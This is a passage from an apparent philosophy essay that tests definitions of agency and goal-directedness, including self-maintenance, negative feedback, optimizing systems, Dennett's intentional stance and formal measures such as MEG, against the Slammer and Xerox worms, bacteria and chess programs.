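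Slammer replicated, with the help already described, but it had no work cycle of its own. Its instructions formed a loop that sent a packet on each pass, but this was a cycle of computation. The host's power supply and circuits did the physical work, as they would for any program. The Xerox worm fails for the same reason, despite its repairs.

Kauffman's definition works well for the worms but not for mules. It requires replication, which a mule is incapable of, yet he says that all free-living organisms are autonomous agents. One could reply that a mule's cells divide, but then the cells would satisfy the definition rather than the mule. The replication requirement also makes agency depend on a continuing lineage again, and it is hard to see why having offspring should affect whether an animal acts on its own behalf when it looks for food.

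### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency, and replication is not among them. An agent must define itself as an individual, be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and regulate that interaction according to its own norms. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

The first condition, individuality, rules out systems whose boundaries depend on an observer. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. A living cell separates itself from its surroundings by producing the membrane and the reactions inside it. Barandiaran and colleagues generalize from the cell, proposing that every component process in an individual system depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if cut off from the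 rest.

A copy of Slammer does not have this structure. Sending a packet depends on calculating an address, but the calculation doesn't depend on the sending and would continue if every packet were lost. The population doesn't have it either, because a copy needs a parent to start but needs no other copy afterwards. Earlier it was unclear whether "the worm" should mean one copy or all of them. On this account, that uncertainty is evidence that Slammer is not an individual, because the observer alone decides which one to count.

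The second condition is interactional asymmetry. When two systems interact, each affects the other, so something more has to mark one of them as the source of an action. Barandiaran and colleagues express the idea in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is in Q

S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions on their interaction. In the first two equations, which are symmetrical, the change in each system depends on the states of both. In the third, the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T. For example, someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips fall in much the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on the ground to falling through the air.

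Slammer arguably meets this condition, because its instructions made its host repeatedly contact new machines. But the condition isn't very demanding, since even a Parkinson's tremor meets it, according to Barandiaran and colleagues.

The tremor does not meet the third condition, normativity, which requires that something count as success or failure for the system itself and that the system regulate its interaction accordingly. For a cell, conditions are good or bad depending on whether its reactions can continue. When a mother cat pulls her kitten closer to keep it warm, the kitten's need is met, but the action is the mother's because she does the regulating.

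It is hard to find anything that counts as failure for a copy of Slammer. A packet that reaches an immune machine leaves the sender unchanged. The arithmetic mistakes in the address rule count as mistakes only relative to what the author presumably wanted, and Barandiaran and colleagues don't accept norms that come from a designer or observer. The lineage could fail in a slightly clearer sense, because it would have died out if no packet had ever reached a vulnerable machine. But the population didn't regulate anything, because nothing in it adjusted the sending in response to success or failure.

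The Xerox worm comes closer to meeting all three conditions. People kept reclaiming machines, so the segments would eventually have disappeared if they had not replaced one another, and the worm changed its contacts with other machines to replace them. Its target size was something like a norm, but Shoch and Hupp chose it. The worm needed only one working segment to exist, and the rest were a safety margin. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a footnote that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, independently of the system's current state and organization, acts as an external constraint on the system. By that standard the Xerox worm fails the third condition, though less obviously than Slammer.

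These conditions make their definition of an agent as an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its interactions more precise. "Adaptively" means that the regulation helps maintain some of the system's own processes. The definition therefore already includes a form of adaptivity, which other theorists add to autopoiesis.

### Whether computer viruses are alive

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that living systems qualify as agents whenever their survival requires them to regulate their interactions. An argument that computer viruses are alive would therefore help show that they are agents. Koh and Ling (2013) make such an argument in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, using a two-part definition of life. Under the first part, a system is alive if it has a boundary, a program that can change, an energy system, and the capacity to adapt and to regenerate itself. Under the second, an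 incomplete system is also alive if it contains a program and can join with other things to form a living system that serves its purpose. The second part covers biological viruses, which turn a cell into a producer of viruses.

Koh and Ling conclude that a computer virus in the part of a disk that starts the operating system is as alive as a bacterium, because it becomes active by itself whenever the computer starts. They consider other computer viruses at least as alive as biological viruses.

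Some steps in this argument are weak. Koh and Ling say computer viruses have a metabolism because they use electricity and processor time, a point they attribute to Spafford, but every running program uses both. The comparison with biological viruses has a more basic problem. Koh and Ling say that an incomplete system qualifies only if the whole it helps to form is alive. A cell is alive before a virus enters it and has built its own machinery. A computer running a virus does not grow or regenerate its circuits, so it is doubtful that the whole is alive by their definition.

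Slammer poses a further difficulty for this argument because its program never changed. Even if an argument of this kind succeeded, it would not settle the question of agency. A system that counts as alive only because it can become part of a living whole may maintain nothing on its own, in which case the whole would be a better candidate for agency than the virus.

### Self-maintenance without agency

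For some theorists, a system that maintained itself would still not necessarily be an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, call persistence "too permissive" as a sufficient condition, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all behave in stable or recurring ways. They distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates its own constraints, the relatively lasting structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that channel faster processes.
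- Goal-directedness means that its organization favours states in which it can continue to exist.
- Agency requires, in addition, an internal structure that the system itself produces and maintains, and with which it selects among possible interactions in light of what may happen later.
- Open-endedness is the ability to change the range of possibilities from which it selects.

López-Díaz and Gershenson allow for systems that have some of these features without the others, and the features need not appear in a fixed order. One of their examples is a population of polymer vesicles, tiny artificial compartments. Katla and colleagues reported in 2025 that these vesicles grow and reproduce, and the population may also show heritable variation. López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that the vesicles are full agents and compare them to a negative control, a case where a sound test should find very little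 agency.

They also propose a way to measure how far a system produces its own "interpreters", the structures that connect signals or symbols with their effects. Their Semantic Closure Index is, in slightly simplified notation,

SCI = Σ W(i) · a(i) · b(i) / Σ W(i)

where the sums run over all the interpreters i that the system needs. W(i) is the importance of an interpreter to the system's survival. The value of a(i) is 1 if processes inside the system produce or maintain the interpreter and 0 if they don't, and b(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the function it serves. In a bacterium, the molecules that read the genes are themselves products of the cell, so the index should be high. Slammer's interpreter is the host's processor, which came from a factory, so its index is zero.

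The Xerox worm would score zero too if its only interpreters were processors. But the code that responded to a missing "I am alive" message by searching for a new machine was arguably an interpreter as well. If that code counts, the index would be above zero, because the worm reproduced it in each new segment. López-Díaz and Gershenson present the index as a first approximation and insist that any claim about self-production depends on the boundary and scale the investigator chooses. The index therefore can't settle the argument over Witten's verdict, but it does make clear that the argument depends on what counts as an interpreter.

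### Programs that maintain nothing

The main objection to requiring self-maintenance is that it excludes almost all software, however capable, and not only worms. On this view a bacterium is an agent, but a chess program that can plan many moves ahead and beat any human player is not, because it does not produce or repair any of its parts.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, accepts and defends this consequence. He argues that organisms manufacture themselves, so they have a goal that nobody gave them, to go on existing. An algorithm receives its instructions, data and computing environment from outside, so it always acts on behalf of someone else. Jaeger applies this to large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text. Learning from data makes their objectives less direct, he says, but people still set them. A larger model would be no closer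 to agency, because it would still lack the necessary kind of organization. The argument doesn't depend on what programs can do, so better performance alone would not refute it.

Jaeger grants that programs can imitate self-production. Researchers have simulated it in grids of simple units that change state by fixed rules, and in formal systems whose operations can rewrite their own rules. But he thinks an imitation is extremely unlikely to have everything essential to a living system. His main reason is that engineers design computers to run any software on the same hardware, whereas in a living cell hardware and software are inseparable. Genes specify the enzymes that read genes, and those enzymes fold into working shapes only in the chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

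Other supporters of the self-maintenance condition don't restrict it to living matter. Barandiaran and colleagues say the interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or social habits. López-Díaz and Gershenson use the term "neomachines" for constructed systems that would partly produce and revise their own means of sensing and control, and they think these might eventually be entirely artificial. They agree with Jaeger that current AI systems lack the required organization.

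The Xerox worm is a useful test of this disagreement because it wasn't a simulation. A simulated cell produces no real molecules, but the worm loaded new segments into computers, and those segments were physical states of memory. Jaeger could still say that the worm never produced the hardware that ran them. This is a good reply if an agent must make its own interpreter. It fails if an agent only has to maintain the organization that distinguishes it from other things running on the same hardware, and in that case some software could qualify.

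Jaeger's claim about the origin of goals is also weaker than it looks because, as Witten points out, animals' basic goals are built in too. The anatomist J. Z. Young described cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region, whose sensitivity to salt determines how much water the body holds. The animal didn't choose that level, just as the worm didn't choose its target size. Witten therefore finds it unclear how programs with built-in goals differ in principle from animals. Jaeger can answer that the setting serves the animal's own survival, whereas a program's target may serve only its user. That is a real difference, but it concerns who benefits from the goal, and a goal that came from elsewhere can still benefit its owner.

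The chess program does not qualify as an agent on any version of the view, because it lacks self-maintaining organization. Suppose an engineer installed it in a robot that repaired its own circuits and found its own power. The program would play the same moves, so it would be strange if the repairs made its chess-playing an act of agency. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer this objection because they define agency relative to a particular interaction. On their definition, the robot might be an agent when it looked for power but not when it played chess, unless playing helped to sustain it.

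But people also do things that don't help to sustain them, such as going on hunger strike. Barandiaran and colleagues can count this as agency because they allow norms that belong to psychological or cultural forms of life, which sustain themselves in their own way. The striker's commitments might form a network of this kind. This makes the self-maintenance condition more plausible for people but harder to apply, because it is less clear how one commitment produces or repairs another than how molecules in a cell do. It also weakens the case against counting the Xerox worm as an agent. If a network of commitments can qualify without making the brain it depends on, the worm can't be excluded just because it doesn't make its own processors.

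## Goal-directedness as reaching the same end despite disturbance

A chess program doesn't repair itself, but it keeps working toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays. This suggests defining agency by goal-directedness rather than self-maintenance, where goal-directedness means behaving in ways that bring about a particular outcome. On one account, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from different starting points and despite obstacles. That account doesn't require a system to survive or copy itself, so it can include the chess program. Whether it excludes Slammer depends on whether one applies it to a single copy or to the worm and its network together.

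### James's filings and frogs

In his textbook *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the American psychologist William James (1918) compares iron filings near a magnet with Romeo. The filings fly towards the magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another route. Similarly, air bubbles rising in an upturned jar of water get stuck at the top, while a frog in the same position explores until it swims down and out under the rim. Romeo and the frog have a fixed end and can vary their path to it, whereas the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path whether or not it leads to the end.

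James used this as a test for mind, which is more than minimal agency requires, but the test itself concerns behaviour. A useful result is not enough to pass it, because digestion and plant growth also have useful results, and most people attribute those to automatic mechanisms. The physiologists James discusses asked whether the result stayed the same when they altered the machinery. If acid irritates a headless frog's right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one, though the stump sometimes makes useless movements and many frogs pause before using the other foot. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would have moved only the stump.

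A copy of Slammer behaves like the filings, because blocking one packet does not change the next one. James also reports the German author Liebmann's argument that a clock built to run slow cannot notice the error and try to correct it. Slammer likewise could not detect or correct its faulty address rule.

### Negative feedback

James thought that the idea of an end not yet reached helps to determine what intelligent agents do. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed an account of purpose that also applies to machines. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has such a goal,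 but a clock does not, because its movement is orderly without working towards a final condition.

The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the difference between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. Positive feedback adds part of the output back to the input and does not correct errors. Negative feedback can fail. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard and overshoot further, until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to what happens when a patient with a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lifts a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

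"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal at some time, though not necessarily throughout. A snake sees a frog before striking at it, but the strike is too fast for the snake's eyes to guide once it has begun. A copy of Slammer never received a signal from a vulnerable machine, so its behaviour was not purposeful by this standard. The Xerox worm, which had a target number of segments, did have negative feedback, as a thermostat does.

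The account's weak point is its definition of a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that their definition of purposeful behaviour is relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because they find it useful. They define behaviour as any change of an entity in relation to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objects that a perfectly static object would then "behave" whenever the things around it moved. This does little harm to their account of purpose, because they count only active behaviour as purposeful, and a static object's behaviour is not active, since the object supplies no energy.

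Taylor also notes that they never define "correlation". He takes them to mean it in the ordinary sense, that two things stand in some mutual relationship. In that sense, the definition excludes very little. A firework that lands on a roof has reached a definite position relative to the roof, so the definition allows someone to call the roof its goal.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that he emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, including the criteria for purpose and the claim that a system may reach a final condition. A stricter account would have to specify which final conditions count as goals.

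### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a definition that does this without mentioning signals or interpretation. He treats a system and its surroundings as one physical whole. He calls that whole an optimizing system if it tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a configuration in a smaller set within it, the target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. A disturbance that leaves the system in the basin changes its path but not the outcome. The tendency disappears if a disturbance is large enough to push the system out of the basin.

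One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with another positive number while the program is running, the next steps bring it back towards the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a variable in the middle of a calculation.

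A ball rolling into a valley is also an optimizing system. Billiard balls in motion are not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. Flint treats the difference as a matter of degree. The ball still reaches the bottom of the valley after a push, but not if a barrier blocks the slope. With a robot working to get it to the bottom, the ball gets there despite either disturbance.

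He doesn't offer this as a definition of agency. He counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows towards its full size even after losing branches, but not as a goal-directed agent. His definition of an optimizing system is still the most exact available statement of the idea that a goal is an end reached despite disturbance, so it matters whether a worm satisfies it.

### A worm and its network

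The simplest model of a spreading worm treats it like an epidemic. Let a be the share of vulnerable hosts that carry a copy. Then

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

The factor a appears because more infected hosts send more packets, and the factor 1 − a appears because packets that reach already infected hosts cause no new infections. K is the rate at which one copy infects new hosts when nearly all hosts are still clean. When a is small, 1 − a is close to 1 and the infected share doubles every (ln 2)/K seconds. Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds therefore gives a K of about 0.082 per second.

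The packet rate provides a rough check. An average copy sent about 4,000 packets a second into a range of some 4.3 billion addresses, about 75,000 of which belonged to vulnerable hosts. That gives 0.07 new infections per second per copy, which is reasonably close.

The solution of the equation is

ln(a/(1 − a)) = ln(a₀/(1 − a₀)) + Kt

where a₀ is the share at the start. With one infected host among 75,000, the first term on the right is about −11.2. At 90 percent infected, the left side is about 2.2. The difference of 13.4, divided by K, gives about 165 seconds, or just under three minutes.

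The worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within the first ten minutes, according to the measurements, so it probably spread more slowly than the model predicts. The model keeps K constant, but K fell once copies had to compete for network capacity, and individual connections may well have filled up before overall growth slowed. The model also assumes that every copy can reach every host, but mistakes in the address rule prevented this.

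These corrections affect the speed but not the direction. In the model, the infected share a tends to 1 from any starting value above zero. If administrators restart enough machines at once to cut the infected share from 90 percent to 1 percent but don't fix the flaw, the worm returns to 90 percent in about 83 seconds. Close to a = 1, the remaining gap halves every 8.5 seconds.

The worm and its network therefore count as an optimizing system. The basin contains every pattern of infected and clean hosts in which at least one host is infected, and the target set contains those in which, say, at least 90 percent are infected. Like Flint's other examples, the system has limits. It leaves the basin if every copy stops at once, or if administrators repair the flaw on most machines.

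But the copies do nothing to bring about this convergence except repeat the same action. The factor 1 − a resembles an error signal only in the formula, where it measures how far the population is from its target and growth slows as it shrinks. The number of clean hosts changes how often packets reach one, but no copy responds to that number, whereas a torpedo changes its behavior in response to error. When a reaches 1, every copy still sends as fast as the network allows, while a torpedo on course stops turning. The other factor, a, is positive feedback, which by Rosenblueth and colleagues' account does not correct errors.

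A forest fire behaves in the same way. It spreads faster as more trees burn and slows as fuel runs out. If firefighters put out a patch that still has fuel, the surrounding flames can reignite it, and the fire can start in many different places and still burn the forest. But the fire stops at a strip of bare ground, as the filings stop at the card. A definition of goal-directedness that required only convergence would include the fire and the worm along with the bacterium and the chess program.

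### How small the target is

One might try to separate these cases by how much a system achieves. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes ranking all possible outcomes from worse to better, then dividing the number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one by the total number. The result, p, is the chance that a randomly selected outcome would be at least as good. The optimization power is log₂(1/p) bits, so reaching an outcome in the best thousandth takes about ten bits.

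Slammer can serve as an illustration, though Yudkowsky does not discuss worms. Suppose that more infected hosts count as better, and that all patterns of infected and clean hosts are equally likely. There are 2 to the power of 75,000 patterns. The share with at least 90 percent infected is roughly

2^(−75,000 × (1 − H))

where H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469. That is about 2 to the power of −39,800, so the measure credits the worm and its network with some 39,800 bits.

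The figure is this large because it counts each pattern of infected hosts as a separate outcome. If one counts only how many hosts carry a copy, there are 75,001 possible outcomes, from 0 to 75,000. About a tenth of these are at or above 90 percent infection, so the same outbreak scores 3.3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, compares outcomes with a default distribution, which may represent what one expects if nobody acts. If the default is a network without the worm, 90 percent infection has zero probability and the score is infinite. If the default is a network where one copy is already running and nobody intervenes, that outcome is nearly certain and the score is close to zero.

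The number of bits also doesn't measure how sophisticated a system is. A reader of Yudkowsky's post named Toby imagined a program that has to output ten million bits with no two neighbours different. Only two outputs succeed, so a few lines of code score 9,999,999 bits. Another reader imagined an AI that vaporizes a coin to make sure it won't land heads, then builds vast machinery to check that the coin is really gone. That AI scores about one bit. Yudkowsky replied to Toby that the task looks easy only because people see the solution at once, and that someone testing random outputs would find it extremely hard. He considers the impressiveness of a solution a more complicated notion, to be built on top of this one. That is a fair defence, but it means that a high score isn't evidence that the worm resembles a bacterium more than a fire does.

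Flint's requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin raises the same difficulty. He doesn't say how much smaller, so a target set that leaves out a single configuration in the basin would technically qualify. He says that the universe, which tends towards maximum disorder, is at best an extremely weak optimizing system, because disordered configurations already make up almost the whole space. One critic drew the opposite conclusion, that a system is a strong optimizer if it gets nearly everything into its target.

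Another critic noted that one can enlarge the basin as much as one likes without making the program better at anything. For example, if a program sets a variable to zero at every step, giving the variable more digits increases the number of possible starting values, while the target remains a single value.

The choice of basin also matters. Flint denies that a capped bottle of water is an optimizing system, partly because he takes the basin to be the arrangements with all the water inside, which is also the target set. If the basin also included arrangements with water outside, a bottle with an ordinary cap would still not qualify, because water that is outside stays there. A bottle whose cap let molecules in but not out would qualify, since all the water in a sealed room would eventually end up inside. The two bottles differ in how water moves in and out, which is clear without comparing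 the sizes of the sets. For the worm, too, how the copies respond to obstacles is more informative than the number of bits.

### Requiring the system to vary its means

James's examples suggest a repair, which is to require that the system do something different when its usual way of reaching the end fails. To test for this, we can compare what the system does after an action succeeds with what it does after the same action fails. The system varies its means if its response to failure differs in a way that makes reaching the end more likely.

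A copy of Slammer tries the same next address whether its last attempt succeeded or failed. It may seem to pass the test only because each packet goes to a new address, so every failure is followed by an attempt somewhere else. Code Red waited for replies, so a failure could delay its next attempt, but the delay did not help it spread.

It is harder to decide whether a population of worm copies is goal-directed. A host that one copy can never reach may still be on another copy's list of addresses, so from a distance the population looks as if it is finding a way round an obstacle, as Romeo does when he climbs the wall. The population has to be compared with Romeo as a whole, since no single cell in his brain looks for a way round, just as no single copy does. Romeo as a whole starts climbing because the wall is there, whereas the second copy was already sending packets to its own list and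 would have done so even if the first had succeeded. The population tries many routes at once, and an obstacle on one doesn't change how it uses the others.

The repair therefore excludes Slammer, both as a single copy and as a population, and it excludes the fire for the same reason. Flames that get round the end of a firebreak burn fuel there that they would have burned even without the firebreak. A bacterium passes because it changes direction sooner when the sugar concentration stops rising, and a chess program passes because it responds to a good defence with a different attack.

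A thermostat is a less clear case. If someone opens a window, the thermostat changes what it does by keeping the heating on for longer, but if the heater breaks, it can do nothing else to warm the room. A definition could exclude thermostats by requiring a different kind of action rather than more of the same one. That requirement might also exclude the bacterium, which can do little besides swim on and turn.

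The requirement also needs careful wording to avoid excluding too much. A snake can't correct its strike once it has begun. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation has no intermediate guess to disturb, yet it seems as goal-directed as one that repeatedly adjusts a guess. Both can count as varying their means if we compare different occasions instead of successive steps. The snake strikes in a different direction when the frog is somewhere else, and the program gives a different answer for a different curve. Slammer fails this version too, because the addresses it chose did not depend on where the vulnerable hosts were.

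A worm would pass this test if it had a second method of spreading that it used only when the first failed, and a single conditional instruction would be enough for that. Few people who refuse to call Slammer an agent would change their minds because of one such instruction, so they would have to require more, such as a larger range of responses or the ability to change its own policy.

### Specifying which disturbances count

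A different repair keeps convergence but requires robustness against the right disturbances. Flint measures robustness by how many features of a system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing where the system ends up. Every optimizing system fails under some disturbances. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but not if someone turns it into a cube. A robot moving a vase can adjust if someone shifts the vase, but changing one bit in the robot's memory may disable it.

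An obvious choice is to count only disturbances that leave the system undamaged and its end within reach, such as a wall that Romeo can climb to reach Juliet. If a system had to withstand every disturbance, no agent would qualify, since even a bacterium dies when boiled, for example. If it had to withstand only one, nearly every stable object would count as an agent.

This choice works less well for Slammer than one might expect. Suppose half the addresses on a copy's list stop responding. The copy would find vulnerable hosts faster if it skipped them, but it has no instruction for doing so. Someone defending the worm's goal-directedness could say that hosts beyond those addresses are out of its reach, so the disturbance doesn't count and the copy hasn't failed. To reject that defence, one must judge the copy by what another program could have done in its place. The same defence would apply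 to the filings, since they have no way of moving round a card.

Whether something counts as an optimizing system also depends on where one draws its boundary. A satellite doesn't return to its orbit after a push, so Flint doesn't count it as an optimizing system. But if the system includes the thin air that slows the satellite, and the target is wreckage on the ground, then it is an optimizing system, like the ball in the valley. A motor that keeps the satellite in orbit is then a disturbance, whereas if the target is the orbit, the motor is part of the system and the air is the disturbance.

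An administrator who restarts a worm-infected machine is disturbing the spread if the target is an infected network. If the target is a clean network, the worm is the disturbance, and the administrator is part of the system that brings the target about. The physical events are the same under both descriptions, so one has to ascribe a goal to the system before one can list the obstacles to it.

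## Goal-directedness as the best explanation of behaviour

Goal-directedness can also be defined in terms of how observers predict a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps them predict it. Under a definition based on this idea, a system is an agent to the extent that ascribing goals to it predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does. This definition can include the chess program, and it seems to exclude Slammer, whose mechanism is short and easy to describe. Several researchers have expressed the idea in formulas, which make it possible to check whether it excludes the worm.

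### The physical, design and intentional stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would work out the move from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle but involves far too many variables, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer won't respond. From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and predicts the move from the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player also assumes that the design is good. The player ascribes goals to the computer, such as checkmate, and information, such as the positions of the pieces, and then works out the most rational move.

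A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine malfunctions, while one from the intentional stance fails if the machine malfunctions or the program plays badly. The intentional stance can still be the best one available. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

Dennett calls anything that people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it an intentional system. A thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it, and Dennett doesn't say that it really has beliefs and desires. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when reprogramming it and the physical stance when repairing it. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett adds that the intentional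 stance is the most efficient way to predict some computers. Efficiency matters because one can also predict that a falling stone will reach the ground by saying that it wants to.

Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when we have reason to think a system's design is optimal and the other stances are impractical. Slammer meets neither condition, since its rule for choosing addresses is faulty but easy to follow. Even the design stance requires care, because someone who relied on what the author presumably intended the rule to do would wrongly expect each copy to cover the whole Internet.

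Dennett also imagines travellers who find things on a distant planet that move about, multiply and seem to react to events. If natural selection shaped these things, the travellers can assume that the things respond suitably to common dangers and opportunities, and so can ascribe goals to them. Slammer multiplied too, but every copy ran the same code, so selection had no variation to act on. Multiplying alone therefore does not justify assuming that something is well designed.

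In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a different reason for ascribing goals. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. Bennett points out that a physiological account is unlikely to reveal what these behaviours have in common that other behaviours lack. Ascribing the goal of getting food does reveal it. But everything a copy of Slammer does comes from one short loop, so the mechanical account already unifies its behaviour.

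### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) leaves out the design stance and compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis directly specifies which outputs follow which inputs. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it.

Orseau and colleagues give informal examples of how they expect the comparison to turn out. Newton's laws explain a stone's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire would leave the stone's parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, consists of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers,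 while the goal of winning at Go takes few words to state. They think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward this network even when it reacts to the current position without searching ahead.

The formal version uses Bayes' rule, which tells an observer how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Let M_d be the probability that the device hypotheses together assign to the system's observed outputs, given its inputs, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior plausibility. Let M_g be the same quantity for the agent hypotheses. If the observer starts with even odds, then

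P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Under an agent hypothesis, the system takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The calculation averages over values of ε, so a system that often makes mistakes can still be classified as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses had only four goals, one for each balloon. The device hypotheses made the next move depend on the triangle's last move and on the kind of square in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ fixed rules.

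When the triangle ran in circles, or followed the walls by turning whenever it met one, the device hypotheses predicted its path much better. A rule for turning at walls predicts the second path without any goal, even though an onlooker might say the triangle wanted to avoid them. The numbers below are −ln P for four other paths, where P is the probability that the hypotheses gave to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

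| Path | Device hypotheses | Agent hypotheses | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 were enough. It still favoured the agent hypotheses by nearly 100,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the straight path, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would rarely have got there. The path with a change of direction counted as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals. Without that allowance, the agent figure was 92.14 and the device hypotheses would have been the better explanation.

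The random path most resembles Slammer's behaviour, at least to an observer who doesn't know the address rule. On this path, the triangle came out as a device with probability 0.92. But an observer who gave each of the four moves a one-in-four chance would have scored 138.6, better than either set of hypotheses. The "device" result therefore means only that the agent hypotheses did worse than the device hypotheses.

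Slammer is a much clearer case for an observer who does consider the address rule. Suppose the rival agent hypothesis is that a copy has the goal of infecting as many hosts as possible. The copy has no information about where vulnerable hosts are, so every untried address is an equally good choice, and the hypothesis gives each a probability of about one in 4.3 billion. The address rule predicts each address with certainty, so it gains 32 bits on the agent hypothesis with every packet. Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a device's prior weight for every bit in its description, and Slammer's whole program is 3,008 bits long. If the observer's language for describing devices can run that program directly, the device hypothesis becomes more probable than the agent hypothesis in fewer than a hundred packets, even allowing for the starting values. An average copy sent that many packets in about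 a fortieth of a second.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They represent the goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Since even an incompetent system may have a goal, they don't assume that the system reaches the highest utility. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Randomness here means entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. These maximum entropy policies build in as few assumptions as possible about how the system works. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

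MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

U is the utility function and π is the system's actual policy. D ranges over the decisions, Pa_D is whatever the decision D depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options at D. E_π is the average over what the system actually does, and π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the maximum entropy policy that best predicts it does the same, and the average logarithm of that policy's predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is one bit.

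MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility does not change the score. The score is zero for a system that chooses at random and for a utility that the system's choices cannot affect. It is highest when the system follows either the single best policy or the single worst one, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores one bit. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the simpler version because it measures how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident.

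They also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to travel past a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score of the best policy also fell, because more policies then did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour very well.

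### Two scores for Slammer

MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss worms, so the following calculations are only an illustration. They use the number of infected hosts as the utility and cover a single decision by a copy of Slammer while many vulnerable hosts are still uninfected.

Suppose the copy can either send a packet or stay silent. Sending raises the expected number of infected hosts, so a perfectly competent system whose goal was to maximise that number would always send. A random guess about the copy's action would be right half the time. The score is therefore one bit, the same as for the mouse that always finds the cheese.

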